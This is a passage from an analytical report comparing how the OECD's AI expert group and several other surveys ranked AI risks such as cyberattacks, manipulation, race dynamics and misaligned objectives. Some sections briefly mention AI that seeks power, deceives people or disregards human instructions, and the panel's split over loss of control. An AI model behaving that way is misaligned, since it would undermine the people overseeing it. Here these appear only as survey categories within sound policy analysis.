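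| 8. Slow governance | Governance failure | Very close | Outside the top five |
| 9. Opacity | Lack of transparency or interpretability | Very close | Outside the top five |
| 10. Inequality | Inequality and unemployment | Fairly close, but it adds jobs and working conditions | Outside the top five, but above 10% after mitigation |

The study and the OECD agree less on false information than the names suggest. In the study, "false information" means errors that AI produces or spreads *inadvertently*, as when a chatbot invents a medical fact. The OECD's second risk is mainly about people who deceive others on purpose. The study covers deliberate campaigns under "disinformation and influence", which did not reach the top five for severity.

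The severity scale may be part of the reason, because it classes election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns as "minor" harm to democracy, the same level as a financial loss of up to $1 million. An expert who expected AI to fill every election with fakes but not to topple any government would have had to give a low score.

The match for cyberattacks is also inexact, because the study groups them with engineered viruses and nuclear weapons. That broader category will score higher than one about hacking alone, so the study can't show that its panel would have put cyberattacks by themselves in the top five.

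Even so, three of the OECD's first five risks are in the study's top five, or four if false information counts. Five risks picked at random from the 24 would include at least three of the study's top five about 4% of the time, and at least four about 0.2% of the time, so the overlap is unlikely to be luck. A likelier explanation is that experts on both panels follow much of the same research and news, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be.

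### Dangerous capabilities and misalignment

None of the OECD's ten risks matches the category "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI that is good at things such as deception, designing weapons, hacking, persuasion, or copying itself to other computers. The harm may come from a criminal who uses these abilities, a misaligned system, or an accident. An OECD expert with the same worry would have had to divide it among cyberattacks, manipulation and misaligned objectives.

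This breadth probably helped it rank first. The researchers acknowledge that an AI that helps make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and an expert could count that scenario twice. But a category for capabilities is useful to regulators, who can test whether a model can explain how to make a virus more infectious long before anyone knows who might misuse the model. The OECD doesn't list dangerous capabilities among its risks, but it does recommend research on evaluating them.

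Misalignment seems to rank higher with the OECD, where it is fourth, but the gap is smaller than the ranks suggest. The study's panel gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, roughly the same as race dynamics, and 9% with mitigation. Misalignment must therefore have scored lower on the less extreme outcomes. This fits the study's definition, which includes AI that seeks power or deceives people but counts everyday harm from biased software as discrimination. The OECD's entry includes both, and a broader item tends to score higher.

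According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and concentration of power than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. The OECD's group had split over loss of control in much the same way. Three rounds of exchanging reasons evidently did not resolve the disagreement, which suggests that misunderstood definitions were not its main cause.

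### Are the probabilities too high?

The 21.5% chance of catastrophe within five years depends heavily on the definition of catastrophe. A loss of $100 billion is enough, even if nobody dies. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it during testing because some risks, including cybercrime, already cost more than that each year. Their scale leaves a gap, so a loss of $50 billion is neither severe nor catastrophic.

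The 18 risks also shouldn't be combined into one large probability, because they are not independent (one disaster could count under several headings) and the researchers never asked for a combined estimate. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%.

Another panel answered stricter questions around the time the study came out. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public made forecasts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. One question defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population (over 800 million people) within five years. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause this by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progressed slowly and 1% if it progressed rapidly.

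The same experts also considered a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They gave it a 62% chance by 2050, but at most a 25% chance by 2031. The 2031 estimate is hard to reconcile with that of the MIT and Queensland panel, which gave a 21.5% chance by 2030 to a single category of risk, with the same financial threshold but a threshold of one million deaths instead of 50.

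Two differences in method explain part of this gap. The MIT and Queensland scale also counts harms that aren't measured in deaths or money, such as a total surveillance state. The MIT and Queensland figures are also averages, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. If five experts answer 2%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 80%, the median is 5%, but the single 80% answer raises the average to about 20%.

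The rest of the gap probably comes from who took part. The researchers admit that their panellists are specialists with no proven record in forecasting, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. They describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a generous standard under which 2% and 20% would count as consistent.

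But good general forecasters aren't necessarily a better guide to AI than experts. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked earlier predictions of how well language models would do on three tests. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated the models, superforecasters by more.

| Test | Probability that experts gave to the actual result | Probability that superforecasters gave to it |
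|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

This means that a superforecaster's low estimate is no reason to dismiss a specialist's high one. It doesn't prove the pessimists right, because forecasting test scores is different from forecasting disasters. Superforecasters are also sometimes more worried than experts. In the 2026 forecasts, they gave the smaller harmful event a 70% chance by 2050, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public.

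When comparing rankings, uneven exaggeration matters more than equal exaggeration, which would leave the order unchanged. Each risk had its own set of specialists, and some fields may attract more worried people than others. The estimate for environmental harm, which remained above 10% after mitigation, came from the smallest group.

### Other surveys and lists

In the 2026 forecasts, experts most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as the likely source of a major harmful event, followed by military systems. Transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon came lower. These forecasts support the OECD's first place for cyberattacks better than the MIT and Queensland study does, because they separate cyberattacks from other weapons. They also suggest that failures in critical systems, which the OECD ranked sixth, deserve a higher place,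 at least in a ranking of what might kill dozens of people or cost $100 billion.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey from October 2023, around the time the OECD was collecting its own scores. The survey asked 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. The table shows the five that respondents most often said deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

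| Scenario | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

These answers strongly support the OECD's second place for manipulation, at least as a record of what people in the field feared in 2023. They also put surveillance and inequality closer to the top than the OECD did. The researchers could not rank cyberattacks or race dynamics, because neither was among the eleven scenarios. Their answers on the third scenario show that AI researchers were already worried about engineered viruses when the OECD compiled its list, which makes it harder to explain why the list has no heading on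 biological weapons.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* compares AI with other global risks. More than 1,300 experts from business, government, universities and other organisations rated the severity of 33 risks. They ranked misinformation and disinformation second and cyber insecurity sixth for the next two years. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th for the same period but fifth for the next ten years.

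This survey reverses the order of the OECD's first two risks. The reversal doesn't matter much, because the survey's experts were rating all lying and hacking, including what people do without AI. The jump from 30th to fifth is more informative, because the same people ranked the same item over two years and then over ten. The OECD's importance question had no time limit, so some of the disagreement among its members may have been about when the risks would occur.

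The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the most thorough review of the evidence, but it does not rank the risks. It sorts them into the same three categories as the draft that Bengio showed the Expert Group, and describes how strong the evidence is for each risk. It shows which risks scientists take seriously, but not which ones a government with a limited budget should tackle first. Leaving out a ranking was probably wiser for a group of scientists with very different views, because they would have had to agree on how to weigh a likely small harm against an unlikely huge one.

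### How the question changes the order

The MIT and Queensland panel answered several questions about the same 24 risks, so its results show how much the wording of a question matters. Besides rating severity, each expert could choose up to three risks that concerned them most. The table lists the top five risks on three measures.

| Highest average severity, business as usual | Highest chance of catastrophe, after mitigation | Most often among an expert's top three concerns |
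|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (3.49) | Dangerous capabilities (12%) | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) |
| Race dynamics (3.49) | Weapons and cyberattacks (12%) | Concentration of power (23.5%) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks (3.49) | Environmental harm (12%) | Disinformation and influence (22.1%) |
| Concentration of power (3.47) | Inequality and unemployment (11%) | Loss of a shared reality (21.6%) |
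| False information (3.44) | Concentration of power (11%) | Dangerous capabilities (21.6%) |

Only dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and concentration of power appear in all three columns, so they are the safest answers to what this panel feared most. The rankings of the other risks depend on the measure. Overreliance on AI, for example, came eighth among the experts' concerns but 20th for severity.

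Race dynamics is in the first column only. Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" (quoted in Burnham, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*). When people choose the dangers that worry them most, they may name a cyberattack rather than the competition that led a company to release the hacking tool too early. Asking what governments should focus on makes it easier to name the cause, which may have helped race dynamics reach third place on the OECD's list.

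Deliberate disinformation shows the opposite pattern. It came third among the concerns but missed the top five for severity, partly because a campaign has to do enormous damage to count as severe. The OECD's experts had no such severity scale, so they may have answered more as people do when asked about their concerns. The two surveys took place two years apart, so events in between could also explain some of the difference.

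The OECD's mention of governments may also have pushed certain risks up the list because they seemed to be a government's job. The MIT and Queensland study gives some reason to doubt that this effect was large. Experts in that study separately rated how responsible different groups were for dealing with each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. Governments, regulators and standards bodies received a median of 4 or 5 for most of the 24 risks, as did the developers of general-purpose AI. If experts think governments are partly responsible for nearly every risk, mentioning governments won't raise some risks much above others. The medians are coarse, though, and could hide smaller differences.

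No single wording of the question gives the true order, because people use rankings for different purposes. An insurer needs to know the likely losses, while a minister planning for emergencies needs to know the chance of the worst case. The OECD's question suits a government deciding where to direct its attention, but it can't use the answers to estimate how much harm to expect.

### The forecasts that the OECD planned

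The forecasting exercise with Hypermind could have filled that gap, because it was meant to estimate the probability of the risks the Expert Group had identified. The OECD appears not to have published any results by December 2026. It had described the exercise as an experiment with a method new to the organisation, so it may have decided that the results were not good enough to publish, or it may have kept them for internal use.

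In January 2026, Rafał Kierzenkowski, the OECD official who had presented the plan to the group, described the organisation's forecasting methods to a European Union advisory body. His slides, *Strategic Foresight in Geopolitics* (Kierzenkowski, 2026), give a platform that supports Ukraine as an example of crowd forecasting and a paid Hypermind service as an example of AI forecasting. They contain no forecasts of the Expert Group's risks.

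A week later, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) set out four scenarios, without probabilities, in an OECD working paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They drew on published research, interviews, foresight methods and past trends, and judged all four plausible. They declined to say which was most likely because the experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of progress.

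That caution is understandable, but the OECD published no probabilities, so nobody outside it can tell whether the members who gave loss of control a low score thought it was nearly impossible or not a matter for governments.

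## What does the order reveal about the experts' priorities?

The order reflects what a mixed panel could agree to call important more than what its members feared most. It is also plausible that the experts ranked visible harms above speculative ones, misuse above accidents, or problems that governments can solve above those they can't. Each explanation implies a different order, so the ranking of the ten risks is some evidence of which is right.

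### Visible harms before speculative ones?

The importance score includes probability, which is hard to judge with confidence for something that has never happened. Experts might therefore give a higher score to a harm they have already seen in a mild form. The list fits this explanation fairly well, since the OECD describes all ten risks as "present today" and none of the headings depends on technology that did not exist in 2023.

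The visibility of harms explains which risks made the list better than it explains their order. By 2023, facial recognition had led police to arrest innocent people, yet surveillance came seventh. Race dynamics came third, although their worst effects were still predictions. If the experts had ranked visible harms first, these two risks would probably have swapped places.

The experts' priorities differ from those of the G7 countries, which, according to the OECD, saw disinformation, intellectual property infringement and privacy breaches as the major near-term threats from generative AI. Of these, only disinformation is near the top of the experts' list. Privacy is seventh, and intellectual property has no heading.

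The phrase "present today" is also weak evidence of what the experts were thinking. It appears on a web page about the finished paper, and a disclaimer there attributes the opinions to the page's authors. The survey question wasn't about whether a harm had already begun. The OECD recorded that one expert at the September 2023 meeting complained that the group underappreciated current developments compared with long-term ones, which suggests the group wasn't preoccupied with the present.

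### Misuse before accidents?

The top two risks, cyberattacks and manipulation, both involve people who mean to do harm. There is a good argument for ranking malice above error, because attackers look for the weakest point and keep trying, while an accident takes bad luck. Criminals also have a reason to reuse software that works for them, whereas a company will want to repair software that fails.

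The average places of the four types of risk seem to support this explanation.

| Type of risk | Places on the list | Average place |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 1, 2, 7 | 3.3 |
| Accident | 4, 6 | 5.0 |
| Structural condition | 3, 5, 10 | 6.0 |
| Weak governance | 8, 9 | 8.5 |

However, the pattern could easily be due to chance. Three misuse risks and two accident risks can be ordered by type in ten ways, and in four of them misuse ranks at least as high as it did here. Surveillance may not count as misuse, and without it both misuse risks rank above both accident risks, but even that would happen by chance one time in six.

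A bigger problem is that the list has no heading for chemical and biological attacks, the deadliest kind of misuse. While the survey was still open, the OECD official Alistair Nolan told the experts that chemists can use AI to make materials less toxic, and that somebody could reverse the algorithm to make them more toxic. A panel that cared most about malicious people would presumably have put such attacks on the list, if the survey gave it the chance.

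The early results don't show a preference for either type. OECD staff found that the most important fifth of the items included both frequent misuse by malicious actors and a lack of technical tools for making AI safe.

### Problems that governments can solve?

The survey question was about governments, so experts may have given more points to a risk when they could picture a law or an agency that would help. Several of the priority risks resemble early themes that all scored in the upper half for actionability.

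That evidence is partly circular because staff removed the less actionable items before choosing the themes. It shows that some risks scored well on both scales, but not that the hard problems scored low on importance.

The order suggests that the experts did not favour solvable problems. A government has more control over its own rules than over almost anything else on the list, and it can order companies to disclose how they test their models. Yet slow governance is eighth and opacity ninth, both below cyberattacks and race dynamics. Cyberattacks often come from criminals or hostile states that ignore the law. Race dynamics involves rival powers, while the actionability question covered only what *like-minded* countries could achieve.

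If experts had let actionability influence their view of importance, the importance and actionability scores would tend to rise together. The OECD could settle the question by publishing both scores for all 38 risks. Based on the order alone, this explanation is the least convincing of the four.

### What everyone could agree on?

Averaging can push a risk off the list when part of the panel dismisses it, even if the others feel strongly about it. Loss of control, which split the panel, has no heading of its own, while the broader subject of misaligned objectives came fourth. In September 2023, the OECD also recorded a suggestion from some members to keep the consensus "at a high-level", because the specifics of AI's impacts were generally more divisive.

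The wording of the headings also makes agreement easier. The OECD warns of "excessive" concentration of power and "invasive" surveillance, and both adjectives already imply disapproval. People disagree about how much power is excessive and what kinds of surveillance are invasive, but an expert could score both items highly without answering those questions.

The OECD's publishing process also favours common ground. In June 2024, the co-chairs and the Secretariat proposed using formal OECD publications where "aligned thinking" and the full support of member countries add the most value, and blog posts and working papers for more exploratory ideas. A list of the experts' worst fears would have been hard to publish as a policy paper for review by government delegates.

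The main objection is that a risk can have a high average score even if the experts disagree about it. A disputed risk that averages 8.1 would still rank above an undisputed one that averages 8.0. Some of the ten risks may have been controversial. Concentration of power is probably one of them, because the later MIT and Queensland panel disagreed about it more than about cybercrime. The OECD experts had also said from the start that they did not want a forced consensus.

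This explanation would be doubtful if the unpublished variances showed that the experts disagreed as much about the ten priority risks as about the other 28. Slightly less disagreement about the ten would be only weak evidence for it, because scores near the top of a scale have less room to spread out.

Agreement among the experts still explains more of the ranking than any other factor, including why loss of control is missing and why the headings are so broad. It can't explain why cyberattacks ranked above inequality. Visibility probably mattered there, since people agree more easily about a danger they have already seen.

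### The policies come in a different order

The risk list looks very different from the list of policy priorities, so it probably doesn't show where the experts wanted governments to act first. The table matches each policy in the OECD's summary to the risks it addresses most directly. The matches are approximate, because most policies help a little with several risks.

| Place | Policy priority | Risks it most directly addresses |
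|---|---|---|
| 1 | Liability rules | Failures in critical systems (6th), slow governance (8th), opacity (9th) |
| 2 | Bans on harmful uses | Surveillance (7th), perhaps manipulation (2nd) |
| 3 | Disclosure by developers | Opacity (9th) |
| 4 | Risk management | Misaligned objectives (4th), failures in critical systems (6th) |
| 5 | Limits on race dynamics | Race dynamics (3rd) |
| 6 | Safety research | Misaligned objectives (4th), opacity (9th) |
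| 7 | Preparing the workforce | Perhaps inequality (10th) |
| 8 | Empowering civil society | None in particular |
| 9 | Preventing excessive concentration of power | Concentration of power (5th) |
| 10 | Policies for specific benefits | None |

In the list of policies, two on opacity rank above any on the race between AI companies. None is on cyberattacks, which the experts ranked first among the risks.

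Part of the reason is that a policy that helps with many risks can be more valuable than one that greatly reduces a single risk. Suppose that each of the ten risks causes 100 units of harm. Liability rules that reduce six of them by 5% prevent 30 units, while a cybersecurity programme that reduces cyberattacks by 20% prevents 20. Liability rules would then deserve first place even if they did nothing about the top-ranked risk.

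It probably does little about cyberattacks. A hospital can't recover its losses from an anonymous gang. It might sue the company whose model the gang used, but it would have to show that the attack would have failed, or done less damage, without the model.

The policies partly address cyberattacks. Under safety research, the OECD recommends work on evaluating capabilities that can lead to "dangerous uses", which would include testing how well a model can hack. Other defences, such as backups and faster software updates, aren't AI policies. In 2023, one member of the Expert Group suggested looking beyond AI regulation, with data protection law as the example, but the final ten priorities are nearly all about AI itself. A minister who reads only those ten could easily miss the most useful ways to reduce the top risk, cyberattacks.

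A policy's low rank doesn't necessarily mean that experts cared little about the problem. When they scored a policy's importance, they had to consider how much good it would do and how likely that was. An expert could be very worried about concentrated power and still give competition policy a low score because it might not work. Race dynamics ranked two places lower on the list of policies than on the list of risks, and concentration of power ranked four places lower, which may reflect such doubts. But staff had regrouped the policies by then, so the exact ranks don't mean much.

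Some of the policies address benefits rather than risks. Empowered citizens are one of the OECD's ten benefits, and the last policy is entirely about benefits. The policy list therefore covers more than the risk list, and readers can't infer the experts' biggest worries from either list alone.

### What the group studied next

The group's later choices also fit the ranking poorly. When it met in June 2024, members had seen the draft assessment and suggested subjects for their second year. The OECD's record of the meeting lists AGI, AI agents, risk thresholds, concentration of power, inequality, outdated rules, labour markets and education among the suggestions. Disinformation isn't included, and cyberattacks could only fit under a short item on national security. The co-chairs and the Secretariat gave surveillance, which ranked seventh, as an example of a future impact worth studying.

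On the day the assessment came out, the group discussed three projects for 2025. Yuko Harayama presented them for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative that had just merged its work with the OECD's:

- a study of AI agents, including a way to classify them
- a survey of "red lines" in high-risk industries, to find bans that were both technically and politically feasible
- a collection of tools and good practices for building safety into AI from the start.

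None of these was specifically about cyberattacks or manipulation. One expert thought the work on red lines was well timed because the EU's first bans were about to take effect, but warned that bans might block useful applications.

Members liked the proposals but preferred to use the group's particular skill, writing scenarios. According to the OECD, they settled on some scenarios that would explore how AI's capabilities might develop and others that would explore how those capabilities might affect areas such as healthcare, education, energy or children's lives.

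In March 2025 the group launched two projects, one on capability scenarios and one on agents. According to the OECD (2025), the plan was to describe four possible futures, from a plateau to transformative progress, and judge how likely each was. Members questioned the target year of 2035 because progress could be extremely fast, and agreed that earlier dates such as 2027 and 2030 would be useful too.

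Some also wanted the scenarios to include how well AI was aligned with human values, how widely people used it and whether a few developers controlled the best models. Others replied that scenarios with too many variables would be impossible to compare. The suggested compromise was to start with technical capabilities and add the rest later, which meant postponing two of the experts' top five risks, misaligned objectives and concentration of power.

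The following year, Hobbs and colleagues published four capability scenarios for 2030 but did not say which was most likely, although doing so was one of the project's original aims.

Loss of control came up again in the project on agents. Francesca Rossi, one of the co-chairs, warned that the parts of an agent system can interact without the user's full control. Members worried about AI that disregards human instructions, and asked whether the user or the developer should be liable. Loss of control had divided them when they discussed a hypothetical AGI, but it was easier to discuss in software that could already send emails and change files.

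The group may still have cared about cyberattacks when it made these choices. The co-chairs wanted work that was "narrow, deep, and unique", and members were anxious not to duplicate the work of other organisations, many of which already studied cyberattacks. The choice of capability scenarios still fits the idea that the ranking reflected common ground, because it makes sense to examine the experts' different expectations of AI's progress before asking them to rank the risks again.

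### Whose priorities were they?

The ranking reflects the views of people the OECD brought together, not a random sample of experts. The OECD's *AI Futures* page describes the members as coming from government, the private sector, academia and civil society. Some of these sectors had far more members than others. The table groups the 49 people on the July 2023 list who did not work for or advise the OECD into sectors, based on their listed employers. A few could reasonably go in another row.

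| Sector | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 17 | 35% |
| Think tanks, charities, foundations and professional bodies | 16 | 33% |
| Companies | 9 | 18% |
| Governments and the European Commission | 6 | 12% |
| Independent | 1 | 2% |

About two-thirds of the experts came from universities and non-profit organisations. This makes it unlikely that AI companies dictated the order, and it may have helped concentration of power reach fifth place. Readers can't check this, because the OECD hasn't published scores by sector and held the meetings under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what.

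Few of the experts specialised in cybersecurity. The OECD described the group's expertise as including healthcare, education, robotics, human cognition, defence, philosophy and ethics, and none of the listed job titles includes cybersecurity, though some members surely knew a good deal about it. Later tests of AI models showed that the group was right to take the cybersecurity risk seriously, but the risk's first place in the ranking was largely the judgement of well-informed generalists.

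Inviting a few different experts could have changed the order. At least seven of the 49 were known for work on extreme or long-term risks, including Stuart Russell, Toby Ord and people from the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. If these seven had given loss of control a 10 and the other 42 had given it an average of 5, its overall average would have been 5.7, compared with 5 without them. If the averages of all 38 risks had been spread evenly between 5 and 9, the extra 0.7 points would have moved it up about six places.

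Seven out of 49 is probably a larger share than a random selection of AI researchers would have contained. It is therefore hard to argue that loss of control is missing from the list because the panel excluded people who worry about it. A different panel might have ranked it even lower.

The panel was also geographically narrow. The OECD counted members from at least 21 countries, but no employer on the list was based in Africa, Latin America, China or India. People in poorer countries might have ranked inequality higher than tenth, since they could fall behind. Chinese experts might have described race dynamics differently, or given more weight to their country's dependence on foreign chips.

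Famous researchers are not necessarily typical. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices represented the field. The OECD's panel can't answer that question because it included several of those voices and was about one-eightieth the size.

In June 2024, one member of the Expert Group proposed asking more experts about AI safety, particularly those in universities and civil society, because governments already consulted companies regularly. The OECD's later survey on risk thresholds reached more people but did not ask them to rank the 38 risks again.
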